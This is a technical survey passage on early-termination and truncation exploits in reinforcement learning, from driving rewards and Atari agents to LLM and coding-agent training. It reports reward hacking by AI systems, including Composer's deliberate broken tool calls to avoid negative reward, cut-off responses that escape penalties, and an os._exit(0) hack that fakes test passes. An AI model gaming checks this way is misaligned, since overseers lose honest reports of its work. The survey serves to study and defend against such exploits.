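A reward of zero for giving up is sensible in some tasks. For example, a car with less than an even chance of arriving safely should stay in the garage. The *LTL2Action* rule goes wrong in the robot's case because it treats a fall down the stairs the same as not setting out. A test that Knox, Allievi and colleagues devised for published reward functions, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), shows that the rule is also far too lenient toward risk.

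"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 papers that train agents to drive and examines 10 of them closely, mostly with help from the original researchers. For nine of the 10, the total reward of two imaginary trips could be calculated. In one trip the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays safely parked. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash the higher total. The calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all of the papers use in training.

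Their second test brings in the successful trip and asks how often a car may crash before the reward function would rather leave it parked. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the point of indifference satisfies

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward of a trip. None of the nine functions demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would still approve a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver.

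The *LTL2Action* rule, with +1 for arriving, −1 for a crash that the labels record and 0 for staying parked, gives a break-even success rate of p = 1/2. If each crash comes halfway through a trip, the conversion that Knox and colleagues use makes this one collision every 1.5 trip lengths, or every 15 kilometres for 10-kilometre trips. A designer who lowers the −1 to make the car more careful also raises the success rate below which ending the episode is the better policy. With −9 for a crash, the car should drive only if it arrives safely at least 90 percent of the time. Early in training no policy is that good, so an unlabeled way of ending the run would have a higher expected reward than practising.

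These results describe reward functions but do not show that any car learned to crash on purpose. A completed trip usually earns more than either alternative, so a competent driver has no reason to crash. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that trial and error had removed them, because all eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until the trained agent behaved acceptably. They warn that a reward tuned this way may suit only the situations where the agent was tested. A reward taken directly from a formula would not get even that check unless somebody watched what the agent learned.

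### Trained agents that died on purpose or finished early

The best-known case of a trained agent dying deliberately comes from the Atari game Road Runner. Earlier researchers had found that agents learn to get themselves killed at a precise moment late in Level 1, because the game then repeats part of that level, where they earn more points than on the harder Level 2. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent this in *Trial without Error*. A person watched the agent for the first four and a half hours and blocked every action that was about to make it lose a life on Level 1. A neural network trained on those decisions then took over.

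The network kept deaths rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames of the game the death rate climbed almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote, a situation in which the network failed to detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training examples and retrained the network. The rate then fell from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

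This case is related to the early-termination exploit but is not an instance of it, because dying in Road Runner does not end the run. The agent gains because the game sends it back to an easier place, whereas the robot in the stairwell gains because nothing more happens. The case still shows that a learning agent can find a way to increase its reward by dying at the right moment, and can find a second way after somebody blocks the first.

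A high death rate alone doesn't show that the reward favors dying. In the same experiments, the death rate jumped several times before the agent found its trick, but the score fell during those jumps, so they were simply failures. Only the later rise came with a higher score. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty for dying so large that no later points could make up for it, and these agents never stopped dying completely. In Road Runner, such an agent sometimes got stuck with a policy that killed it quickly and lost a lot of reward. In Pong, where the forbidden act was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, the researchers traced the persistent failures to forgetting. The agent had to repeat the mistake from time to time to relearn how bad it was. When they stopped the learning and removed the randomness from the agent's choices, it attempted no forbidden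 moves.

A closer match to the robot's case comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert and has no reward function of its own. In the adversarial version, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given move came from the expert, and the software computes the agent's reward from D. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, pointed out that the usual programs give zero reward after the end of an episode without anyone having decided that this is right. Three common formulas for the reward then favor different run lengths:

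| Reward per step | Sign | What the agent gains from |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | always positive | staying in the episode |
| log D | always negative | leaving the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D) | either | leaving early in training, when D is low |

At the start of training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert. If D is 0.1, the third formula gives a reward of about −2.2 per step, so 100 steps of bad imitation total about −220, while falling immediately gives about −2.2. Kostrikov and colleagues say that agents in this situation commonly finish their episodes early instead of trying to imitate the expert. The robot with a per-step penalty and a bonus too far away has the same incentive.

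A small example with three states shows the opposite bias. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, which ends the episode. With the always-positive formula, a fully trained discriminator and γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78. An agent that first goes back to the beginning and then follows the expert's route gets 2.44, although the backward move earns nothing, and each further loop adds more. On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, where speed mattered, an agent with this reward completely failed to reproduce the expert's behavior from 600 recordings.

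In the most telling experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues used no expert and fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every move, which gave the agent the same positive reward at each step whatever it did. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot must hop forward without falling, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score. It could have learned only from the length of the episode. Their remedy is to have the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, so that ending early reduces the agent's total reward if the expert would not have done it.

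None of these agents learned from a temporal logic formula. Neither did the coding agent in *SWE-World* (2026), whose runs became drastically shorter after training step 20, when it began submitting short, invalid solutions that a reward model accepted. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published controlled test of the exploit under an LTLf reward. Such a test would train the same agent on the same formula with and without a way to end the run.

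The closest experiment is by Adalat and Belardinelli, who compare a true-or-false monitor, a graded monitor and the original hand-written reward in 12 environments. They vary the reward but not the ways an episode can end. In Taxi, agents with the true-or-false monitor completed 46.5 percent of the task on average, against 71.2 percent with the hand-written reward. In Island Navigation, a small grid world designed to test safety, they completed 76.4 percent against 96.8 percent. In Frozen Lake, the monitor did slightly better, with 62.2 percent against 58.9 percent. The lower scores could mean that agents ended episodes early or that they rarely found the reward. The completion score can't distinguish these explanations because it is a single number taken at the last step, whether the episode ended in success, in another terminal state or at a time limit.

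## How does training code treat termination and truncation?

Whether an agent earns more by falling than by working depends on the reward that would follow. A learning agent has to estimate that reward, so its training code needs a rule for the last step of an episode. The code can treat the episode as over, with no further reward, or as a run that would have continued.

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow it. Most algorithms learn it by bootstrapping. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, they move their estimate of V(s) toward a target that uses their current estimate of V(s′) in place of the rewards not yet observed.

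y = r + γ(1 − d) V(s′)

The flag d is 1 if s′ is a terminal state and 0 otherwise. No reward follows a terminal state, so its value is zero and the target is just r. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a missing flag as the most common one-line mistake in such calculations, because the agent then learns "fake continuation values" for the time after the episode ends.

Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe a time limit, by contrast, as a rather arbitrary cutoff. The agent could have kept acting and collecting rewards, so the code should keep the value estimate for the last state. In their example, a car races over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is treated as a termination, the car may cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later. If it is treated as a truncation, the car should drive as if the race continued, which is slower but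 safer.

Suppose the robot gets −1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the next state has an estimated value of −50 because a long delivery lies ahead. If the episode ends at this step, the target depends entirely on the flag:

| Flag | Target |
|---|---|
| Terminated | −1 |
| Truncated | −1 + 0.99 × (−50) = −50.5 |

If a time limit ended the run and the code marks it as a termination, the target is 49.5 too high because it leaves out future penalties. An agent that cannot observe the elapsed time attributes this increase to whatever state it was in at the cutoff. For example, a robot that waits in a corner forever at −1 per step has a true value of −100. If a 200-step limit ends the run on one in 200 of its visits to the corner and the code marks each of these as a termination, the estimated value settles near −67. The same error makes positive values too low. At +1 per step, staying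 is worth 100 but is estimated at 67, so a single reward of 80 for ending the run with a satisfied formula would wrongly look better than continuing.

The opposite error is to mark a fall as truncation, which adds the discounted value estimate for the next state to the target even though the robot can earn no reward after falling. If that estimate is +50, the target is 48.5, and the robot has almost no reason to avoid the fall. If it is −50, the target is −50.5 and falling no longer offers an escape, so the wrong flag happens to remove the incentive to fall. The estimate is unreliable in both cases because the robot never acts from the bottom of the stairwell, so no later experience corrects it. A neural network instead bases it on similar-looking states, such as the square beside the stairs.

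*ReBound* (2026), on training fast-driving cars without manual resets, shows that if even a real collision is treated as terminal, the learned value covers only the rewards up to the first collision. It therefore doesn't reflect the time a car needs to recover afterwards.

### When the limit belongs to the task

A time limit can count as either termination or truncation, depending on what the designer wants. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish the two cases in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent has to do well within a fixed period, the limit is part of the task and the value after it is zero. The agent then needs the remaining time as an input, which they call time-awareness, because otherwise it can't tell apart situations that differ only in the time left. If the task has no natural end and the limit is only there to vary the training data, the code should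 bootstrap from the last state, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

Their smallest example has two states. In the first, the agent can stay for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. It can't leave the second state, where it receives a penalty of 1 at every step. The best plan is to jump on the last step, so that the episode ends before any penalty. An agent can learn this if it observes the time, but otherwise it does best never to jump.

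In a second example, a small grid has a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, and an episode lasts three steps. Pardo and colleagues trained three agents:

- The time-aware agent went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise stayed where it was.
- The agent that bootstrapped at the limit always headed for the goal worth 50, which is right if time is unlimited.
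- The standard agent, with no clock and every timeout marked as a termination, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not arrive. That is wrong for both tasks.

They also compared agents on 19 simulated control tasks, using PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. Adding the remaining time to the input significantly improved performance, especially without discounting, where the standard version often diverged. In Hopper, with a limit of 300 steps, the time-aware agent learned to leap forward just before the end, which gained distance because the episode ended before the agent could fall. Without discounting, the standard agent sometimes learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

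That leap is useful if the task lasts 300 steps, but it is a failure if the robot should keep hopping. To study continued movement, Pardo and colleagues trained Hopper and a two-legged walker on 300-step episodes and tested them for up to a million steps. Bootstrapping at the limit significantly outperformed standard PPO. With bootstrapping, the hopper learned to keep going for at least a million steps, or about two hours, even when training episodes lasted only 200 steps. Bootstrapping also did better when agents had to push a cube to one target after another, a task without any terminal state. Those agents trained on 50-step episodes and were tested on 1,000 steps.

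Wrong flags also cause problems for the many algorithms that learn repeatedly from a buffer of old steps. The agent times out in different places as it improves, so old endings become misleading. Earlier researchers had found that large buffers badly slowed learning in a grid world with a 200-step limit. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the problem over 30 random seeds and almost eliminated it by bootstrapping at timeouts.

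Over a finite trace, the temporal logic specification G F dock only requires the robot to be at its dock on the last step. A robot that can see how much time is left can spend the rest of the run anywhere and arrive just in time. It satisfies the specification without ending the run early, so this isn't an early-termination exploit.

### One flag becomes two

OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium and for years the most common software interface, made the distinction between termination and truncation easy to miss. After each step, it returned an observation, a reward, a flag called *done* and a dictionary of extra information. *Done* was true for both, and only an entry in the dictionary recorded whether a time limit was the cause.

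The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, found that many implementations ignored that entry and treated all episode endings the same way. On 21 July 2022 the maintainers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a standard algorithm that learns to play video games by bootstrapping), and only the TensorFlow Agents tutorial was correct. Google had noticed the problem and designed its own interface, which returns a discount factor in place of *done*.

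Gym 0.26 split the *done* flag into *terminated* and *truncated*. The maintainers deliberately made a change that broke old code. They had considered a *done* flag with the extra information hidden inside it, but old code would have stayed wrong without raising an error. Returning a discount factor had the same drawback and would also have put part of the learning method into the environment.

The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* corrects the update target by replacing (1 − done) with (1 − terminated). The guide also offers a shortcut for old programs, which sets *done* to "terminated or truncated". This works for deciding when to start a new episode, but using it in the update target restores the old error of treating truncation as termination.

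Someone still has to decide whether to flag each ending as a termination or a truncation. Gymnasium's documentation counts success, failure and falling over as terminations, and time limits and leaving the permitted area as truncations. The robot in the stairwell has both fallen and left the permitted area. If the fall is flagged as a termination, its future value is zero, which is better than continuing whenever continuing has a negative value. A truncation flag would instead give it the unreliable estimate described above.

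In mjlab, a library for training simulated robots, the designer registers each ending condition separately. According to mjlab's *Terminations* page, a condition counts as a truncation if the designer sets an option called time_out, and otherwise as a failure. Ready-made conditions cover the time limit, a body that tilts too far, a body that drops too low, and invalid numbers in the physics simulation. A designer who forgets the option on the time limit repeats the old Gym error of treating a timeout as a failure. Without the option on the invalid-numbers condition, training counts all reward after the simulator breaks as zero, so an agent that expects negative total reward from continuing would gain by breaking the simulator.

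*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two-flag rule as standard practice and adds a partial form of termination. The simulator keeps running after a safety violation, but the code multiplies the next state's value by a factor between 0 and 1, with smaller factors for larger violations. This deters violations if the next state's value is positive. In the example above that value is negative, so a factor of 0.4 would raise the target from −50.5 to −20.8, and this formula alone would encourage the violation.

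### A cutoff with a parcel still owed

With a specification, truncation can also leave an obligation unfinished. If the limit cuts a run between a request and its delivery, the robot's monitor is in the state *owing*, and we can't know whether the parcel would have arrived.

To bootstrap correctly, the code needs a value for the pair of environment state and monitor state. *Skill Machines* (2022) gives the reason. An automaton's rewards can depend on earlier events, so they are not Markov in the environment state alone, but they are Markov in the pair. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes learning on such pairs as a popular approach to LTL tasks. With u′ as the monitor's state after it has read the last label, the target at a truncation is

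y = r + γ V(s′, u′)

Suppose a square in the corridor is worth 10 when the robot is *clear* and 4 when it is *owing*, and the robot is *clear* on nine visits in ten. Code that leaves out the monitor learns the average, 9.4. If the time limit cuts the robot off there while it owes a parcel, the code credits it with 9.4 instead of 4, which removes most of the penalty for *owing*.

Even the correct target fails if the only reward is for a satisfying trace at the end. Suppose the software gives a reward of 1 when an episode terminates with the formula true, but at a limit of 1,000 steps it bootstraps without evaluating the formula. A robot that works until the limit never receives the reward, and its value estimates are based only on other estimates. It can get the reward only by ending the run before the limit, either by switching off at the dock or by falling down the stairs, when no parcel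 is owed. The designer could instead treat the limit as part of the task, include the time in the robot's observations, and evaluate the formula at the limit.

Step limits are also normal in work on infinite traces. Yang and colleagues tested several LTL learning tools, and the settings they list include the number of steps after which an episode resets.

Some code avoids estimates by labeling every truncated run as accepted or rejected. Suppose the robot gets 20 requests in 1,000 steps, one at a time, and always delivers 10 steps after each request. It has a parcel to deliver during 200 of those steps, so a cutoff at a random step has a 20 percent chance of interrupting a delivery. Rejecting the interrupted runs penalizes a robot that has done nothing wrong, and a robot that can observe the time may learn to avoid customers near the time limit. Accepting them, as the weak view would, lets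 a robot with a parcel to deliver wait for the limit instead of delivering it.

Bootstrapping lies between these two rules. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) uses recorded runs to estimate whether a robot's policy will eventually complete its task. By default, it treats a timed-out run pessimistically. With bootstrapping, states in that run get a more optimistic estimate if they lead to states that also appear in a successful run. The method consistently had the best score for success and the worst for failure, a trade-off the paper attributes to bootstrapping. Raising the estimates for unfinished runs also raises them for runs that would never have succeeded.

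### Monitors that miss a reset

When the environment starts a new episode, the monitor has to return to its initial state as well. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) makes this part of what a reset means. In a program that keeps the simulator and the monitor as separate objects, a programmer can easily reset only the simulator, and the effect depends on the state the monitor was left in:

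- If it was *owing*, the next episode starts with a debt that no customer in that episode created.
- If it was *failed*, the robot can never satisfy its specification again. Training stalls, so somebody will probably find the mistake.
- If the formula is F dock and the robot has docked once, every later episode passes before the robot has moved. The scores look excellent, so the mistake may survive.

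Resetting only the monitor in the middle of a run is just as harmful, because it cancels whatever the robot owes.

A less visible fault comes from running many copies of an environment in parallel and restarting them automatically. Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, explains Gymnasium's three modes for restarting them. In same-step mode, the call that ends one episode returns the first observation of the next and puts the real last observation in a separate field. In next-step mode, the environment restarts on the following call, and the training code has to discard the meaningless step between episodes. In the third mode, the programmer restarts each copy by hand.

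Suppose every episode begins at the charging station and the labeling function reads the observation returned in same-step mode. When the robot falls down the stairs, the software returns the first observation of the next episode, so the monitor reads {dock} as the last label of the old trace. The trace that ended in a fall then satisfies both F dock and G F dock. If the designer had labeled the stairwell *hazard*, the monitor would have missed that label too.

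Code can also mix up values from different episodes. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for these calculations, points out that the value stored after a truncated step belongs to the next episode and cannot serve as the continuation value. If code uses it anyway, a robot that still has a parcel to deliver gets the value of the next episode's first state.

### Responses that hit a token limit

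Language-model training has a similar problem. The model writes a response in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a program then checks the final answer. A token limit cuts off long responses, often before they contain an answer to check.

Many current systems use GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO has no value estimate to bootstrap from, so the designer must either score truncated responses or leave them out. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) can learn from unfinished responses because it uses the last written state's value as an estimate for the next, unwritten state.

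*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, at first punished truncated responses, as is common. Because this may punish sound reasoning only for its length, the developers tried "overlong filtering", which drops truncated responses from the update. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 30 to 36. They later added a gradual penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at the limit of 20,480, and the score rose from 38 to 41. Under that penalty, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens gets 0.5 instead of 1.

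Filtering spread to agents that repair software over many steps. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) drops runs that reach the limit on context length, steps or time. An agent may stumble on a correct repair and then edit files at random until the limit, and the developers worried that rewarding such a run would reinforce the random edits. In their comparison on a smaller model, filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, a published training recipe, also enables filtering, with limits of 200 turns and 3,600 seconds per run.

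Dropping too many runs can stop learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a case in which many good runs hit the length limit, and filtering silently removed most of the data. The reward went flat, and raising the limit fixed the problem.

### Can a model escape a bad verdict by running over?

Filtering certainly removes the penalty. Take a group of eight responses, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are cut off, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The advantages are:

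| Treatment of cut responses | Right | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Keep in the group's statistics, drop from the update | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Drop from both | 1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |

In the last two rows, a response heading for a wrong answer fares better if it never finishes. Training doesn't reward it for running over the length limit, but does make finishing with a wrong answer less likely.

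*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) expresses overall accuracy as the share of responses that finish multiplied by the accuracy of those that do. Dropping cut-off responses from both calculations trains only the accuracy of finished responses. Suppose that of 100 attempts, 50 are right, 30 are wrong and 20 are cut off. Accuracy among finished responses is 62.5 percent. If 20 of the wrong attempts were cut off instead, it would rise to 83 percent, although the model would still get only 50 right.

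The Skywork team compared the three treatments on a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. When they dropped cut responses from both calculations, accuracy among finished responses rose, but the share of cut responses rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. The team says this appears to be "a form of reward hacking". The middle treatment gave results in between. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, where few responses are cut, the filtered model was no more accurate than before, which suggests it had not become better at solving the problems. Skywork's final recipe counts cut responses as wrong.

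This is the best evidence that a model can escape in this way, but it does not show that the model exceeded the length limit selectively, when its answer would have been wrong. Responses may have grown longer simply because nothing discouraged length. *UloRL* (2025) also found that filtering rapidly increased output length, and went back to counting truncated responses as wrong. In *VL Norm* (2025), filtering produced the longest responses of the methods compared, probably because truncated responses carried no penalty.

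The effect of filtering seems to depend on the length limit, though the results are not fully consistent. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, found that filtering lengthened responses at a limit of 20,000 tokens and shortened them at 8,000, the reverse of what Skywork's rising share of cut responses would suggest. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found filtering useful at short limits, where many sound responses are cut, but worse than no filtering at 32,000. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a later paper on coding models, reports that dropping all cut responses improved results quickly, but they then declined. Dropping only those that met further conditions, such as not repeating themselves, was more stable.

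For software agents, *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the escape can arise without any strategy. Runs that were too long often came from an agent stuck in a loop. Dropping them removed the examples that would have taught it to stop, so looping could become more frequent. The same kind of filter that withholds reward from lucky successes in DeepSWE here lets failures go unpunished. Instead of dropping long runs, the researchers used a penalty that grows with the number of steps.

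In *SWE-Master* (2026), about 20 percent of runs early in training hit a limit and got no reward, and training eventually collapsed. About 24 percent of those runs had already solved the problem, but the agent had kept testing without submitting its work. The developers now submit whatever the agent has produced at the limit. That work gets half the normal reward if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, the same as a wrong solution submitted in time. The developers drop runs only when the infrastructure fails, such as when a container does not start.

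The agent in *SWE-Master* also sees how many steps remain, much like Pardo and colleagues' time-aware agents. *Timely Machine* (2026) tells a language model its time limit and gives no reward after it. Combining this information with filtering would be riskier, because an agent that knows its limit can exceed it on purpose.

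## How do scoring rules let short runs pass?

After training, an evaluator summarizes many runs in a few published numbers. A run that ended early can raise or lower those numbers, depending on what the evaluator divides by, which runs the evaluator counts, and whether the score requires any finished work.

### Two robots and six scores

Suppose two delivery robots each do four runs, with a limit of 100 steps per run. Robot A works until the limit. Robot B usually drives into the unlabeled stairwell while it still has a parcel to deliver.

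| Run | Steps | Steps in a hazard | Ending | Parcel owed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 0 | time limit | no |
| A2 | 100 | 0 | time limit | no |
| A3 | 100 | 1 | time limit | no |
| A4 | 100 | 3 | time limit | no |
| B1 | 20 | 0 | switched off at the dock | no |
| B2 | 10 | 0 | fall | yes |
| B3 | 10 | 0 | fall | yes |
| B4 | 10 | 1 | fall | yes |

The specification is the usual one: never enter a hazard, and follow every request with a delivery.

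| Scoring rule | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard steps per run | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Hazard steps per 100 steps | 1 | 2 |
| Share of runs that satisfy the specification in ordinary LTLf | 50% | 25% |
| The same share, if an obligation cut off by the end counts as met | 50% | 75% |
| The LTLf share, if runs that end in a crash do not count | 50% | 100% |
| Share of runs without a hazard, whatever happened to the parcels | 50% | 75% |

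Robot A does better on hazards per step and ordinary LTLf, and Robot B does better on every other measure. Counting obligations as met when the run ends before they are fulfilled gives the same figures as ignoring the parcels, because the delivery clause then holds on every finite trace. Excluding runs that crashed removes three of Robot B's four runs and keeps only the good one.

Dividing hazards by steps exposes Robot B only because it entered a hazard on the way to the stairs in B4. A third robot that always falls on its second step, before any hazard or request, would average zero hazards both per run and per step, and would satisfy the specification every time. Excluding runs that end in a crash would leave none of this robot's runs to score.

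The published cases of these scoring problems come from systems that don't use temporal formulas, so they are analogues of the early-termination exploit. They show how a scoring rule can affect a short run, whatever language the requirement is written in.

### A hopper with short episodes

Research on safe reinforcement learning commonly reports the total cost per episode, where the agent typically incurs a cost of 1 at each unsafe step. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares five algorithms on seven tasks. Only one task, SafetyHopperVelocity, lets an episode end early. It is a version of the one-legged robot task Hopper that adds a cost for moving too fast.

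During the first third of training, an algorithm called TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than another called SAC-LB, so it looked safer. Its episodes were also significantly shorter, a difference that Eckel and colleagues plot without stating the lengths. They then applied a measure that takes length into account:

1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken streak of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
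2. For each rollout, meaning the batch of episodes collected before the next update, keep the highest of these values.
3. For each third of training, average the highest tenth of the rollout values.

Lower values are safer. A value of 0.85 means that in the worst rollouts, an unbroken unsafe streak filled an average of 85 percent of the episode.

| Measure on SafetyHopperVelocity | TRPO-Lag | SAC-LB |
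|---|---|---|
| Worst streaks, first third of training | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Worst streaks, middle third | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| Worst streaks, last third | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Cost per step over the whole of training | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Cost per episode after training (limit 25) | 15.1 | 369.3 |

The ranking reverses only in the first third of training. Over all of training, TRPO-Lag's cost per step is less than a quarter of SAC-LB's, and only TRPO-Lag ends below the cost limit.

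Even the early reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. A rollout contained ten episodes for TRPO-Lag and one for SAC-LB, and the second step keeps the highest value in the rollout. TRPO-Lag would therefore tend to come out worse even if both algorithms produced the same kind of episodes, since the highest of ten values usually exceeds a single one. The results are also averages over only three training runs. Eckel and colleagues warn that agents might learn to keep their costs low by ending episodes early, but they do not report an agent that did. At the start of training, a hopper falls over soon even if it hasn't learned to end episodes early.

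### Stopping a car before its next mistake

The clearest case of people ending runs early to exploit a scoring rule comes from the public leaderboard for CARLA, a driving simulator. Teams compete by submitting software that drives a car along set routes. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, R, times an infraction penalty, P, which starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction.

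CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defined the penalty as a product, with a factor p below 1 for each type of infraction:

P = p₁^(n₁) · p₂^(n₂) · …

where n₁, n₂ and so on count the infractions of each type. Progress adds to the score while infractions multiply it, so on a long route the infractions win. Suppose a car commits one infraction in every tenth of the route, each with a factor of 0.7. It scores 10.3 if it stops after three tenths and 2.8 if it finishes.

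Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) pointed out this flaw in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, after their entry placed first on one track of the 2024 challenge and second on the other. The official validation routes average 12.4 kilometres, with around 100 traffic scenarios each, so a car has many chances to lose points. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) reports that the effect is strongest on long routes, and for those it uses a normalized score that Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed.

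CARLA's maintainers confirmed that teams had found they could score highly by making the simulation end after a certain part of the route, and had done so. Teams could do this in several ways, because the leaderboard ends a route if the car strays more than 30 metres from it, takes no action for 180 seconds, or runs code that produces an error. The human entrants chose when to stop, so the case doesn't show that a driving policy learned from reward to end the simulation early.

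In March 2025 the leaderboard changed the penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the new formula:

P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

The coefficient c is 0.7 for hitting another vehicle and 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian. If the car in the example hits another vehicle in every tenth of the route, it now scores 9.7 after three tenths and 12.5 at the end. When infractions occur at a steady rate, driving farther always raises the score. According to CARLA, stopping early will therefore no longer work.

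That conclusion is too strong if a team can tell where the danger lies. Write s for the sum c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … so far. Driving on from completion R₁ and sum s₁ to completion R₂ and sum s₂ lowers the score whenever

R₂ / R₁ < (1 + s₂) / (1 + s₁)

The new formula no longer rewards stopping at an arbitrary point, but it still rewards stopping just before a serious mistake. A car that has covered 90 percent of a route without an infraction has 90 points. If it goes on to finish the route but hits a pedestrian in the last tenth, it ends with 50.

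### Runs that crash, and code that exits first

Leaving out a run is fair if the simulator broke down for reasons unrelated to the agent, but it is hard to tell such a breakdown from one the agent caused. CARLA's current leaderboard ends the route and moves on to the next if the agent's own code fails, but it can repeat the route if the server or the connection fails. Version 1 gave zero points for any route on which the software crashed, according to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023). Under the current rules, the route keeps the points earned before the crash, so a well-timed crash of the car's own software can still raise its score, like any other early stop. Both versions count the route in the average, so a crash cannot remove a bad result from it.

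*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that learned to exploit a rule for discarding runs. Cursor trains the model, Composer, on interactions with real users. Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. The developers at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, which meant that it could not bring a negative reward. Composer learned to make a broken call deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers then counted broken calls as negative examples.

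The experiments with token limits could not establish that a model escapes specifically when it is likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues report this for Composer, but they give no figures for how often it broke its calls and don't explain how they established intent. They also report a subtler form of escape, in which Composer learned to ask the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not lower its score. The developers noticed that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward.

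A length penalty can make crashing attractive even if crashed runs are still counted. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), on training agents to repair software, notes that when the penalty grows with the share of the budget used, "dying early becomes cheap". Suppose a failed repair earns 0 and the penalty reaches 0.5 at 100 turns. An agent that exits after two turns loses 0.01, while one that fails after using all 100 loses 0.5. The developers therefore give −1 for a malformed tool call or a response that breaks off. A run that uses up its turns or context still gets 0, because the agent made a real attempt.

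An evaluator can also report the kinds of failure separately. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents under strict security policies, sorts failed runs by when they ended. A run that used at least 95 percent of its time budget is a timeout, one among the shortest tenth for its task is an early stop, and any other failure is a wrong solution. It excludes only a few errors by the model provider or the checking software. All three kinds still count as failures, so an agent cannot improve its score by stopping early. Readers can also see how often agents stopped early.

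In coding tasks, an agent's program can sometimes end its own test early. A simple test harness runs the submitted solution and a series of assertions in one process, then uses the exit code the process returns to decide whether the solution passed. By convention, 0 means success, and a failed assertion stops the process with a nonzero code. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a submission that calls os._exit(0) at its start. This ends the process before the first assertion runs, and the harness records a pass.

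The harness applies the weak view of an unfinished run, under which a solution passes if nothing has gone wrong yet. A harness that required evidence of completed assertions would find none. Another hack in the same study replaces part of the testing software so that it reports every test as passed. This hack doesn't need to shorten the run, so only the exit-code hack resembles the robot's fall.

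The study includes multiple-choice questions about how the hack works. One tells a model not to hack the reward, then asks whether calling os._exit(0) follows that rule or breaks it. A model that doesn't understand what the call does to the tests could mistake it for a safeguard.

### Benchmarks that an idle agent can pass

Some benchmarks give credit to an agent that does nothing. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer-service requests with access to a company's database. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow anyone to change. The agent should look up the rules and decline, but the scorer checks only that the database is unchanged at the end.

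Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such tasks make up 38 percent of the airline set and 6 percent of the retail set. An agent that returns empty responses passes all of them. It therefore scored 38 percent on the airline tasks, higher than the 35 percent scored by an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model of the time. Zhu and colleagues found a similar fault in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, where the language model judging answers accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer was "N/A".

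In temporal terms, "leave the database unchanged" is a bare "always", so it is one of the prefix-closed formulas.

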